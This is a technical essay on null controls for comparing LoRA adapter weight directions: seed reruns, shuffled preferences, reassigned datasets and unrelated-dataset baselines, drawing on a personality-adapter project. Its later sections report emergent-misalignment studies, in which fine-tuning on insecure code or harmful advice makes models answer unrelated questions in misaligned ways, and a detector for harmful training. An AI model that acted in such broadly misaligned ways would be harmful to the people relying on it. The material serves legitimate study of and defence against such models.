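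To check the predicted shrinkage, the project also compared the cosine between a retrained trait i and an original trait j with the cosine between i and j in the original run. If the fixed-A account is right, the points should lie on a line with slope r/d, or 0.025. The measured slope, which the project calls the attenuation, was 0.0265.

This slope also gives a better estimate of how much of each adapter recurred. An adapter that recurred completely should have a cosine of about 0.0265 with its twin, and the measured average was 0.0181, 68 per cent of that. The remaining third would be specific to one start or one data order. The earlier estimate of 0.7 assumed plain gradient descent, whereas the slope comes from the trained adapters and so already includes Adam's effects.

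Several nearly equal correlations appear in the project's pages, and they belong to different comparisons:

| Correlation | What it compares | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9955 to 0.9969 | One start's similarity table with another's | 100 |
| 0.9966, rounded to 0.997 | Cosines between runs with cosines within the original run, same training objective | 40 |
| 0.9947, rounded to 0.995 | The same two kinds of cosine, objective unspecified | 40 |

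The 0.9966 comes from the persona-curvature wiki and the 0.9947 from Personality in weight space. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* describes 0.997 as the correlation between the two seeds' tables, but the wiki's index and the regression both link it to cosines between runs. Rotating one run would leave a correlation between two within-run tables unchanged, but would change a correlation based on cosines between runs.

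### A shrinkage that the prediction does not explain

After preference training, the project fine-tuned each adapter's model on about 12,000 passages that the model had written in character, training a new LoRA adapter with its own random A matrix. The project repeated both stages for 15 traits from another start. Each of the 15 second-stage adapters matched its counterpart from the other start, and the two starts' tables correlated at 0.978. But the attenuation was 0.116, which is 4.6 times the prediction, and the wiki's index lists it as unexplained.

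*Full OCT persona replication* gives a slope of 0.0321 for the same adapters. This slope is smaller because it is measured against cosines between merged adapters, which combine both stages and vary much more from pair to pair. The figure to compare with r/d is 0.116, because it uses the second stage's own table.

Movement of A is the most likely cause, since A moved much further in this stage than in preference training. The second-stage adapters also share a large component, and *Full OCT persona replication* attributes the anomaly to it. This component would give the A matrices common input directions to move towards. If one input direction dominated the gradient, moving A along it by only 2.6 per cent of A's norm would raise the attenuation to 0.116.

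*Stage-two geometry* reports that the trained A matrices from the two starts overlap at 0.022, about what random subspaces would show. This is weak evidence against a common direction, because the overlap averages over 64 dimensions and a partial turn towards one such direction would barely change it. Comparing the movements A − A₀ between starts would test this directly.

### The verdict that the project withdrew

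The project's own script had rejected all of this structure. It printed "The geometry is seed noise" and declared every effect void because the average cosine between a trait and its retrained twin, 0.0167, was lower than the typical cosine between different traits of the same factor and pole, 0.2467 (see *The null control arms*).

The experiment compared a cosine between starts with a cosine within one start. Because r/d was 0.025, the retrained twins could not have come near 0.2467 even if training had reproduced every adapter perfectly. The project had set its pass mark at 0.2447 before the experiment, and *Method lessons* calls this a bar in the wrong units. As a safeguard, it suggests asking what value the measurement would give if the effect under test were completely real. Here that value is about 0.025, so the test could not have passed.

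*Source contradictions* gives the cosines between starts for the other classes of pairs, which make the comparison fair:

| Retrained trait compared with | Mean cosine between starts |
|---|---|
| Its own twin | 0.0167 |
| Traits of the same factor and pole | 0.0059 |
| Traits of a different factor | 0.0013 |
| Traits of the same factor and opposite pole | −0.0027 |

The twins are nearly three times as similar as their closest relatives, and opposite traits still point apart.

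The project was justified in dropping its preregistered criterion, though doing so after failing it would normally be suspicious. The ceiling of r/d depends only on the rank and width, and the identification test that supports the new conclusion could have failed. The retraining omitted two terms of the original training objective, so the two runs differed in more than their seeds. When the project repeated the retraining with the correct objective, the same-trait cosine rose from 0.0167 to 0.0181.

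### What a matching arrangement leaves open

A reproduced arrangement does not show that any single direction recurs, because rotating all the adapters in a run together changes every direction but leaves the table unchanged. The evidence that the personality adapters share something between starts comes from the identification test and the cosines between runs, not from the 0.996.

The table can also be computed directly from the training text. For the 100 earlier traits, the persona-curvature project used a small language model to turn the replies into vectors, then subtracted each trait's average rejected reply from its average preferred one. The similarities among these text vectors correlated at 0.911 with those among the adapters, after centring both tables. No adapter contributed to the text table, so most of the arrangement was already in the data. Its recurrence shows that the same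 text reliably produces the same pattern, but not how the model represents personality.

Two sets of directions can match well as a whole even when one interesting direction fails to recur. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* describes a direction in the adapters' five-factor space that lay 54.8 degrees from the nearest trait, which the project at first took for a disposition without an English name. The project rebuilt the direction from the prompted activations, giving each trait the same weight as before. The rebuilt direction lay 47.8 degrees from the nearest trait, compared with 47.7 for shuffled weights, even though the two spaces had matched well overall.

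The same kind of reconstruction would work between seeds. A principal component is a weighted sum of adapters, as *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* explains, so an analyst can apply the original weights to the retrained adapters to get the corresponding update. The new update's cosine with the original would probably still be small. But the analyst could test whether the direction's effect recurs by adding each update to the base model at the same strength and comparing the replies with those from shuffled weights.

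## Training on shuffled labels and reassigned datasets

A direction that recurs when an adapter is retrained on its original data could come from the labels, the text, or the training format. Null adapters, which are trained the same way on data that lacks one kind of information, help separate these explanations. The strength of this evidence depends on what information was removed, and shuffling labels removes far more than assigning intact datasets the wrong names.

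### Earlier uses of random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on completely random labels. The networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Successful training therefore doesn't show that the labels were meaningful.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues used the same idea in 2018 to check saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer. They trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled ones, then compared the maps. Some widely used methods gave similar maps for both networks, so those maps could not show what the first network had learned from the correct labels.

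John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a similar control for probes in 2019. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. A flexible probe could memorise each word's random label, so its high accuracy on real grammatical labels was weak evidence about the language model. They proposed judging a probe by how much more accurate it was on the real task than on the control.

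In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed that even training on random labels aligns the principal components of a network's weights with those of its input data. After this training, their image networks learned a new task faster than networks trained from scratch. If LoRA adapters behave similarly, a direction could recur under random labels because the inputs vary strongly along it.

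### Random class labels

For an adapter that classifies text, the simplest null is an adapter trained with the labels shuffled among the training examples. Shuffling is better than drawing new labels because it keeps the number of examples in each class the same. If 90 per cent of the examples are positive, drawing positive and negative labels with equal probability would remove that imbalance as well as the link between text and label.

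The null adapter can still learn the answer format. Suppose the model has to answer "positive" or "negative". Before fine-tuning, it might begin its answer in many other ways, but it can learn to use only these two words from random labels just as it does from real ones. With balanced classes, learning the format alone lowers the average loss to log 2, or about 0.69. To get below that, the adapter has to memorise individual examples, which is often feasible when there are only a few hundred.

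A direction shared by the real and null adapters may therefore encode the answer format or a prominent feature of the inputs. The training loss is a rough guide to what the null adapter learned. A loss near 0.69 suggests that it learned only the format, and a loss near zero indicates that it memorised the training examples. The null adapter's accuracy on new examples should be at chance. If it is well above that, the labels probably still contain information that the analyst meant to remove.

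### Swapped preferences

For preference data, which have no class labels, an analyst can swap the chosen and rejected replies in half of the pairs. Swapping them in every pair would not work, because it would train the opposite preference.

The loss function of DPO, the method that trained the personality adapters, shows why half is the right fraction. Let p be the model in training and p₀ the model before it. For a chosen reply c and a rejected reply r, the loss is

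```
m     =  [log p(c) - log p0(c)]  -  [log p(r) - log p0(r)]
loss  =  -log σ(βm)
```

where σ is the logistic function and β a fixed constant. At the start p equals p₀, so m is zero, and gradient descent moves the weights along ∇log p(c) − ∇log p(r). Swapping the replies reverses this vector exactly.

Each pair's vector is the sum of a part μ common to all pairs, such as "warmer", and a part specific to that pair. When half of the pairs are swapped, the common parts cancel and the specific parts remain. If there are 445 pairs, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other and three times as long as μ, the average of the specific parts is only 0.14 times as long as μ. The common parts cancel less completely in later training steps, because the model can memorise which reply was preferred in each pair.

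The number of swaps should be fixed in advance, because a coin flip for each pair would typically leave about 5 per cent of μ, with a random sign, whereas swapping exactly 222 of 445 pairs leaves 0.2 per cent. *The null control arms* describes swapping a fixed half of the pairs for the personality adapters, so that the scrambling removes the same fraction for every trait. The project left the other pairs byte-identical and kept the prompts, their order and the hyperparameters.

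Swapping removes the information that distinguished the traits in the project's earlier set of 100. According to the persona-curvature wiki, averages of the preferred replies alone looked alike for almost every trait, and even opposite poles of one factor had a cosine of 0.793. Subtracting the rejected replies lowered that cosine to −0.247.

This also makes swapped preferences a weak null. The null adapters have little left in common to learn, so a real adapter can look different from them merely because it learned something coherent. An untrained adapter is an even weaker null. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the average push of a trained LoRA had a cosine of 0.64 with that of a simpler adapter trained on the same data, while a rank-8 LoRA with random weights had a cosine of 0.06.

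Even the random adapter shifted different inputs in similar directions, which an analyst might mistake for learning. Its shifts had an average cosine of 0.66 with their common direction, compared with 0.84 for the trained LoRA. Activations on different inputs have a lot in common, so a random matrix tends to push them the same way. Shifting most inputs along one line is therefore weak evidence of training unless the same line recurs across retrained adapters.

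### Intact datasets under the wrong names

Reassignment leaves every dataset intact and changes only the names. For example, the adapter called "active" trains on the data for "thrifty", and the one called "cold" trains on the data for "pleasant". The assignment should be a random derangement, which is a reordering in which no dataset keeps its own name. About 37 per cent of random reorderings are derangements, so an analyst can redraw until one comes up.

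Adapters trained on reassigned datasets still learn real content, so a claim about names has to hold for the correctly named adapters and fail for the reassigned ones. If adapters named for related traits are just as close together when the names are false, the similarity comes from something all the datasets share. Adapters trained on shuffled labels can't show this because they lack most of what coherent training produces.

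Reassignment is most useful when someone interprets the adapters. An interpreter who sees the name "active" may find energy in whatever text the adapter responds to. Giving the interpreter the adapters under false names tests for this. If the thrifty adapter, labeled "active", gets an interpretation about energy, the interpretation came from the name.

### When a null adapter's update is smaller

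A real adapter may shift activations more than a null one only because its update is larger. With swapped preferences, gradients cancel and so start small, but the final update need not be small, because Adam rescales each entry's step and weak gradients can still produce steps of ordinary size. Random class labels may give a larger update than real ones, because memorising them takes many separate adjustments. The norm of every null update should therefore be reported alongside the results.

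It is useful to compare the real and null adapters twice, once as trained and once with the null update scaled to the real update's norm. The first comparison measures the effect of training, and the second measures what the direction does at a given strength. Scaling is better than training the null adapter for longer until the norms match, which would change the recipe. It is also useful to compare the null adapter with an earlier checkpoint from the real run, taken when the real update was as large as the null adapter's final one.

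A larger update can raise the cosine between runs with different random starts. Rescaling alone does not change a cosine, but a larger update usually means that A has moved further from its starting point. In the earlier example, doubling A's component along one dominant direction quadrupled the expected cosine. A real arm could therefore show four times the agreement of a null arm even if the gradients were equally consistent in both. Comparing the output directions separately reduces this problem.

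### The personality null arms

The persona-curvature project trained 100 adapters on shuffled labels and 100 on reassigned datasets to compare with its 134 real adapters. Both null sets cover the 100 adjectives from the Big Five list, each of which has a published factor and a positive or negative pole.

Its main test, factor separation, is the average cosine between traits of the same factor minus the average cosine between traits of different factors, with the sign reversed for opposite poles. A second test, the polarity gap, is the difference between same-pole and opposite-pole cosines within a factor. Both tests first remove the strongest shared direction.

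| | Real | Shuffled labels | Reassigned datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 134 | 100 | 100 |
| Factor separation | +0.1216 | +0.0001 | +0.0075 |
| p-value | 0.00005 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Polarity gap | +0.2393 | +0.0002 | +0.0174 |
| p-value | 0.00005 | 0.44 | 0.023 |
| Participation ratio | 25.7 | 99.4 | 23.9 |
| Real components above this null | | 11 | 0 |

Under the rule set before training, the claim would fail if either null arm reached a separation of about +0.12 with p below 0.05. This rule was lenient, because a null arm with half the real effect would not have counted against the claim. The reassigned arm reached 6 per cent of the real separation and the shuffled arm about 0.1 per cent.

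The participation ratio measures how many dimensions a set of adapters effectively occupies. If the principal components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Variances of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)²/(3² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 36/12 = 3. One dominant component gives a value near 1, and k equal components give k. For n adapters of equal length, the formula simplifies to n/(1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the average squared cosine between different adapters.

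The shuffled adapters' ratio of 99.4 is almost the maximum for 100 adapters and corresponds to a typical cosine of only 0.0075. The real adapters' ratio of 25.7 corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.178, and the reassigned adapters' ratio of 23.9 to 0.179. These last two ratios differ slightly, almost entirely because the two sets contain different numbers of adapters. With the real set's cosines, 100 adapters would have a ratio of about 24.2.

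The principal components follow the same pattern. Eleven components of the real set explain more variance than their counterparts in the shuffled set, but none explains more than its counterpart in the reassigned set. People often choose how many components to interpret by looking for an elbow, the point where the curve of explained variance levels off. The reassigned adapters produce a similar curve even though their names are wrong, and *Personality in weight space* does not claim that the elbow is usable.

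### Structure and position

The two null arms indicate that coherent preference data produce a low-dimensional structure, because the structure disappears when half the preferences are swapped but remains when only the dataset names are wrong. They also indicate that an adapter's training dataset determines its position in that structure, because agreement with the Big Five labels nearly vanishes under the wrong names.

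*Factor analysis of the null arms* (2026) makes the division clearer. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables that could explain a table of correlations, and the project kept only factors stronger than those in simulated random data. This left nine factors for the real adapters, eight for the reassigned and none for the shuffled. The counts depend on the sample size assumed in the simulation. At 150 observations the real and reassigned sets had five factors each, while at 20,000 even the shuffled set had ten.

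The project then compared five factors from each null set with five from the real set by taking the cosine between the traits' weights on each factor. Under their false names, the reassigned adapters' factors had an average absolute cosine of 0.178 with the real ones, about the same as the shuffled adapters' 0.172. When the project gave each reassigned adapter the name of the data it had trained on, the average rose to 0.991.

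*Factor analysis of the null arms* acknowledges that this is not an independent replication. The reassigned "active" adapter used the same data and seed as the real "thrifty" one, so it is nearly a second copy. This overlap also limits the other results. Principal components do not depend on adapter names, so copies of real adapters were bound to have nearly the same components as the originals. Finding none above the reassigned null therefore doesn't mean the real structure is weak.

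The labelled tests didn't need new training either. If training never uses the name, shuffling the names on the existing table of similarities gives almost the same control. Retraining is worthwhile if the name could enter the prompts or determine a setting, and using a new seed would also test replication.

### Three faults in the controls

The null arms failed in three ways before the project had a fair comparison. Each time, the real and null runs differed in something besides the intended scrambling, or would have if training had gone ahead.

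The first fault was an incorrect LoRA scale. The real adapters used s = 128/64 = 2, but the training script's default divided by the square root of the rank, giving s = 128/8 = 16. The correct option was set only in the command that launched the real adapters. The project trained 240 control adapters, including 40 seed reruns, at eight times the intended scale and had to discard them. Under plain gradient descent, the first update grows with s², so it would have been 64 times too large.

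Checking the planning file would not have revealed the error. *Source contradictions* notes that the file lists the square-root rule as the default, while the saved records of all 134 real runs show a scale of 2. The project now sets the scale explicitly for the null arms. An analyst should compare the settings each run recorded, not the planned settings.

Another attempt would have trained on the wrong data. The script computed a checksum, a short code that changes if a file changes, from the data on the training machine and compared it with the checksum of the intended dataset. The two did not match for "assertive" in the reassigned arm or "fretful" in the shuffled arm, so training stopped at a cost of 54 cents. A checksum of the prompts alone had passed because all the arms use the same prompts. If the script had checked only the prompts, real data in a null arm could have made the project's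 finding look like an artifact.

The third fault was that the real and null adapters had trained with different losses. The real adapters had trained with DPO plus two smaller terms, one that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply and one that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The null adapters had trained with DPO alone. The project found the mismatch only after the first results were in, by reading the public code of a related study that uses the extra terms in every run. The project's comparison script no longer matches adapters whose recorded losses differ.

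The project retrained both null arms with the full objective in September 2026. The main results hardly changed:

| | Shuffled, first run | Shuffled, matched | Reassigned, first run | Reassigned, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor separation | +0.0001 | +0.0001 | +0.0075 | +0.0080 |
| Participation ratio | 99.4 | 99.0 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Real components above this null | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

### Two results without an explanation

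The project lists the reassigned arm's polarity gap of +0.0174 as unexplained, though chance may explain it. Its p-value of 0.023 was one of roughly 36, and 36 independent tests with no real effect would produce about 0.8 p-values that low on average. The matched rerun gave almost the same gap, +0.0177, but it used the same assignment of false names. If that assignment by chance put a few related datasets under related names, the rerun would reproduce the resulting gap.

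A clustering result in the matched shuffled arm is harder to dismiss. The project grouped the adapters without using their labels and compared the groups with the Big Five factors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The real adapters scored 0.099. The shuffled adapters scored 0.004 in the first run and 0.060 in the matched run. The matched score had a p-value of 0.001, which would stay below 0.05 even if multiplied by 36.

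The extra loss term for preferred replies could be responsible. Swapping a pair reverses its DPO gradient but not this term, which trains on the other reply instead. A "warm" adapter would learn from equal numbers of warm and cold replies, and could pick up vocabulary they share. That would make traits of one factor slightly alike without separating their poles, so factor separation, which counts opposite poles with a reversed sign, would not detect it. The typical cosine between shuffled adapters rose from 0.0075 to 0.0103 in the matched run, as expected under this explanation. The rerun added both loss terms at the same time, so the next test would be to retrain the shuffled arm with only the preferred-reply term removed.

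## Training on unrelated datasets

Training an adapter on an unrelated dataset tests whether a direction appears without the data it was thought to come from. Shuffling labels or reassigning datasets doesn't test this, because shuffled labels leave the adapter little coherent content to learn and reassigned datasets teach it real content under the wrong name. If a direction called "caution" appears in an adapter trained on cooking questions, something other than the caution data produced it, possibly the answer format, the writing style, the loss function or LoRA itself.

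Generic components of this kind can be large. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf measured the cosine between the first training step on a dataset and the weight change that most favours misaligned answers over aligned ones. Insecure code gave 0.0192, but ordinary chat data gave 0.0233, and insecure code with the link between prompt and answer destroyed gave 0.0316. A random direction gave 0.0000029, so comparing insecure code only with that baseline would make it look special. When Nadaf presented the same code as teaching material, the first step favoured misaligned answers only about 7 per cent less, and only this difference can come from the apparent intent behind the code.

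### Choosing comparison datasets

A single unrelated dataset differs from the original in many ways at once, so it helps to have several at increasing distances:

| Comparison dataset | If the direction also appears there |
|---|---|
| Same prompts, answers without the behaviour | The topic or the prompts are enough to produce it |
| Another topic, same template and answer length | The format or writing style is enough |
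| Another topic and another format | Fine-tuning this base model with this recipe is enough |

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used the closest kind of comparison. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained on a benign counterpart with the same prompts but harmless answers, using the same settings and seed. Misbehaviour outside the training topic barely rose in the benign models, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself explained the increase after harmful training.

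They compared behaviour, for which a shared seed is an advantage. For a comparison of directions, it matters that two adapters with the same seed may also have the same initial A matrix. This makes it easy to subtract one adapter from the other, but evidence that a direction recurs should come from pairs with different initial matrices.

The datasets should also match in the number of examples, the number of training steps and the number of tokens that count towards the loss. Example length can distort the comparison even when the settings are identical. Pulici and colleagues found that their training library cut every example at 1,024 tokens by default. Their template put the article first and the answer last, so for 44 per cent of the articles no training example kept any part of its answer. With this limit, adapters trained without the article seemed to answer questions better than adapters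 trained with it, by 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the adapters trained without the article were worse by 0.049. An analyst should therefore count the tokens that reach the loss after truncation, separately for prompts and answers.

### Subtracting what the datasets share

If every adapter contains a generic component, it makes sense to subtract it before looking for the behaviour, but the mean of the adapters under study also contains the behaviour. Suppose three adapters trained on harmful data each consist of a generic part of length 3, a harmful part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1, all perpendicular. Their pairwise cosines are 13/14, or 0.93. Subtracting their mean removes both the generic and harmful parts and leaves cosines of −0.5, as it would for any three adapters whose individual parts are unrelated.

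The mean should come from the comparison adapters instead. With ten benign adapters that have the same generic part and individual parts of length 1, subtracting their mean removes the generic part but keeps the harmful part, leaving the harmful adapters with a pairwise cosine of 4.1/5.1, or 0.80.

This subtraction adds a little spurious similarity between the two harmful adapters, because it removes the same imperfect estimate of the generic part from both. With m comparison adapters, their cosine would be 1/(m + 1) even if there were no harmful part, which is 0.09 for ten and 0.33 for two. Splitting the comparison adapters in half and subtracting a different half's mean from each harmful adapter removes this bias. All the adapters in one subtraction need the same starting A, since otherwise their generic parts lie in different coordinates and the mean captures almost none of them.

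In a set of traits with opposite poles, the overall mean is safer, because the poles largely cancel in it. For the 100 traits on Qwen2.5-3B, the persona-curvature wiki gives average cosines before and after centring:

| Pair of traits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same factor, same pole | 0.450 | 0.375 |
| Same factor, opposite pole | −0.209 | −0.343 |
| Different factors | 0.095 | −0.014 |

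We can learn little from the last row, because centring forces the average cosine close to zero. The first two rows show that the poles were already opposed before centring and that the shared part had masked some of this opposition. Emotional Stability has 6 positive adjectives and 14 negative ones, which don't fully cancel, so centring probably removes part of that factor too.

Subtracting an adapter's average shift over inputs is more likely to remove the effect than subtracting an average over datasets. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* splits each adapter's shifts into a part common to all inputs and a remainder. In instruction-tuned models, the common part alone kept 87 per cent of the adapter's gain on its task, while removing it left 63 per cent. Subtracting the common part as background would therefore discard much of what the adapter had learned.

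### A direction shared by 134 personalities

The adapters from the second training stage of the persona-curvature project shared a generic component, even though they were supposed to differ. Each of the 134 adapters learned from text that a model had written about itself in a different character. According to *Stage two*, 15.1 per cent of the average adapter's squared norm lay along one direction, the mean of the whole set. The adapters' cosines with that direction averaged 0.389, with a standard deviation of only 0.031.

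All 134 adapters started from the same A matrix, so the shared direction could have come from that initialization. The project checked this using 15 traits it had retrained from a different A. The shared direction accounted for 20.0 per cent of the squared norm in the retrained adapters and 20.2 per cent in the original adapters for the same traits. Both figures are higher than the 15.1 per cent for all 134 adapters only because each adapter contributes more to a mean of 15 than to a mean of 134.

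To find out what the direction does, the project added it to the base model at several strengths. The control used the same 134 adapters, half of them with their signs reversed, scaled to the same norm. This kept ingredients of the same kind and cancelled most of what they had in common. At the highest strength, about five times the amount in a finished persona, the results were:

| Measure | Base model | With shared direction | With control |
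|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that open in character | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Answers with markdown formatting | 88–96% | 46% | 96% |
| Second-person words per 1,000 | 17.5–22.8 | 12.3 | 18.8 |

The direction turned advice addressed to "you" into a first-person account, but at ordinary strengths it added little personality. For 15 traits, a judge's score for the intended trait rose by 22.3 points with the first-stage adapter alone, by 24.5 with that adapter plus 1.28 times the usual amount of the shared direction, and by 30.3 with the complete persona. The 2.2-point gain from adding the direction was indistinguishable from zero.

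To test whether the direction arises only from training on a personality, the project repeated the whole stage five times for a helpful, honest assistant with no distinctive personality. These neutral adapters had a cosine of 0.304 with the shared direction, 78 per cent of the trait adapters' 0.389. This comparison slightly favours the trait adapters, because each contributes to the mean that defines the shared direction. Cosines between individual adapters avoid this bias. They averaged 0.118 between a neutral and a trait adapter, 81 per cent of the 0.145 average between two trait adapters.

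However, the neutral dataset had content of its own. All five neutral adapters had the same nearest neighbour among the 134, the one for "unemotional". The dataset also still consisted of a model describing itself. The experiment therefore shows that a distinctive personality is mostly unnecessary for the direction to appear. Finding out whether self-description is necessary would require training on other text, such as mathematics solutions of the same length.

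Removing the direction did not erase the traits. *Structure of the stage-two adapter space* reports that the centred cosines were small (standard deviation 0.037, compared with 0.167 in the first stage), but the two stages' centred tables correlated at 0.812.

Another generic component appears in the activations but not in the weights. The first-stage and second-stage mean weights have a cosine of 0.000, as expected with different A matrices. But when the project ran both sets of adapters on the same 64 prompts, the two stages' average activation shifts had a cosine of 0.552. Steering along the first-stage mean also produced in-character answers. Preference training and imitation thus pushed the model towards a similar style. The two stages are not independent examples, because the second stage's text came from models that had been through the first.

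### Learning the text instead of the task

A direction can also come from a part of the dataset that the analyst regards as background. Pulici and colleagues tested this by training adapters on questions from one Wikipedia article paired with the text of another. Distances between the adapters' updates had a correlation of 0.217 with differences between the texts and only 0.033 with differences between the sources of the questions. If the adapters had mainly recorded the questions, those with questions on similar subjects should have been close together. The swapped adapters were as far apart as ordinary ones, so they had not simply failed to learn.

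This result probably depends on computing the loss over every token of each example, since most of those tokens belonged to the article. Training on the answer tokens alone might reverse it. Either way, naming a direction in these adapters after the questions would have been a mistake, because the direction reflected the articles.

Similar weights did not identify adapters with useful content, either. For each of 30 further articles, Pulici and colleagues took that article's own adapter and found the nearest of 120 others. The nearest one came from the right subject area in 26 cases, where random choice would give 5. They then applied it to the new article's questions, with and without the article in the prompt:

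| Adapter applied | Score with the article | Recall of facts without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.510 | 0.422 |
| Random | 0.750 | 0.415 |
| Nearest in weights | 0.726 | 0.435 |
| The article's own | 0.818 | 0.507 |

Without the article, the nearest adapter beat a random one by 0.020, with a confidence interval from −0.038 to 0.075. The article's own adapter beat a random one by only 0.091, so the test could have missed a fairly large benefit. The test still shows that finding the right subject area is weak evidence of useful content.

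The random adapter's score with the article present measures the generic component's effect on behaviour. In collections of 16 or more articles, a random adapter recovered 82 per cent of the specialists' advantage over the base model when the article was available, but 2 per cent when it was not. All the adapters had learned to extract answers from a supplied article, and testing them only with the article present would have wrongly attributed that shared skill to each adapter's individual content.

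### Differences that come from the training method

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) examines whether an adapter's weights reveal what it was trained to do. The study used 38 rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some learned from ordinary good replies, and others learned by DPO to prefer the worse reply in pairs about either harmlessness or helpfulness. Among 18 DPO adapters, the first principal component explained 20.6 per cent of the variance and perfectly separated the adapters trained on harmlessness pairs from those trained on helpfulness pairs. This component was unrelated to the number of training steps.

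"Training objective" here means which half of a preference dataset Paul inverted, since the loss was the same for both. All the DPO runs in the main design used seed 42 and 200 training examples, and within each set they differed mainly in how long they trained, so they are probably closer to repeated snapshots of two runs than to independent adapters. Adapters trained on two random, equally harmless samples of preference data might separate just as well. Training on such samples, with several seeds each, would be the appropriate null.

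A detector for harmful training had a related problem. It compared DPO adapters with healthy adapters that had used ordinary supervised fine-tuning and varied seeds, so it could have learned to recognise DPO, or seed 42. The behavioural results also suggest this, because the detector gave both DPO sets a high score although only the harmlessness set passed Paul's threshold for increased compliance with harmful requests. Compliance was 26.6 per cent for the harmlessness set, 15.3 per cent for the helpfulness set and 11.2 per cent for the healthy adapters. Training DPO adapters on the original preferences would separate the effect of DPO from the effect of inverting the preferences.

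Paul then tested the detector on adapters built by inserting steering vectors directly into the LoRA factors. The AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.00 because every steering adapter scored lower than every DPO adapter. A detector trained to find DPO would rank DPO adapters first anyway, though Paul interprets the result as opposite geometry. The steering adapters also produced incoherent text at every strength, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would handle a working adapter from another method.

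LoRA can itself introduce new singular vectors into a weight matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the leading singular vectors of a fine-tuned weight matrix, W + ΔW, with those of the original W. They call a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. LoRA produced intruder dimensions on all six tasks they gave the language model RoBERTa, and also on code and mathematics with LLaMA2-7B, while full fine-tuning almost never did. They could reproduce the effect by adding perpendicular vectors to the original weights, so a new, strong singular vector is not in itself evidence of a new behaviour.

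An intruder dimension may not matter for the task. On one question-matching task, weakening the top intruder dimensions by 30 per cent left accuracy unchanged and reduced the damage to the model's original language ability by a third.

It is still unknown whether the intruders point the same way after retraining. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained with five seeds on one task and found nearly the same number of intruders each time. They conclude in their main text that the seed has no role in the resulting structure, but adapters with equal counts could have intruders in completely different directions. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) adds that the adapter strength at which intruders appear in each layer correlates at 0.88 to 0.93 between seeds, but this doesn't measure their direction either. A proper test would match the intruders' output vectors across seeds and then across unrelated datasets,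 since directions that matched only on the same dataset could reflect its content.

The same caution applies to a subspace shared across many tasks. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that 16 or fewer directions per layer hold most of the information in 500 adapters trained for different tasks on Mistral-7B. If rank-16 adapters all start from the same A matrix and training barely changes it, their input sides will fit in about 16 dimensions whatever they learn. Comparing the output sides, or adapters that started from different A matrices, would be more informative.

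### When different datasets should agree

Some directions should recur across datasets. For example, if bad medical advice and risky financial advice both make a model broadly misaligned, a direction for misalignment should appear in the adapters trained on each and be absent from benign ones. Testing for such a direction therefore requires comparisons with adapters trained on other harmful datasets and on benign data in the same format.

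Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for agreement in the attention heads. Nadaf compared the activation shifts of three published adapters. In a draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared steering vectors from six misaligned models. They ran different nulls:

| Study | Agreement between harmful datasets | Null | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
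| Haseeb and Tahir | Three of the top five heads in common | Random heads from the same layers | Top heads of benign fine-tunes |
| Nadaf | Similarity of 0.90 | Random adapters, 0.11 | Adapters trained on benign data |
| Hunter | From −0.235 to 0.746 | No benign vectors in the similarity table | Benign fine-tunes, and reruns with new seeds |

Haseeb and Tahir found far more overlap than chance would produce, since three random choices of five heads from 368 would have 0.0009 heads in common on average. Returning each model's top five heads to their original outputs also cut misaligned answers, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial model, while random heads had no such effect. But Haseeb and Tahir used the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, to find all three misalignment directions. Heads that respond to the contrast between these texts might rank highly after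 any fine-tuning. Applying the medical model's head replacement to one benign medical model barely changed its preference for misaligned answers, which is some evidence of specificity, but they did not rank the benign model's own heads.

Nadaf's random adapters are a useful check on the arithmetic, since removing a common component from three adapters leaves some agreement even when they share nothing. However, they cannot rule out a direction common to all trained adapters. This matters because generic effects of fine-tuning can be mistaken for effects of a particular dataset. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on a mixture of four harmful datasets raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, and training on a benign mixture with the same number of tokens raised it by 115.2. Yet 26.9 per cent of the model's actual answers were judged misaligned after the harmful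 mixture, compared with 1.0 per cent after the benign one. The rise in log-probability was therefore mostly a generic effect of fine-tuning.

Nadaf also ran a more demanding comparison in the original model, using contrasts between a reckless and a cautious speaker. The resulting subspaces overlapped at 0.513 across four subject areas, 657 times the random level. Subspaces from contrasts in writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so agreement across subjects is easy to obtain. The shared recklessness subspace overlapped the shared style subspace at only 0.182, which is better evidence than the agreement across subjects.

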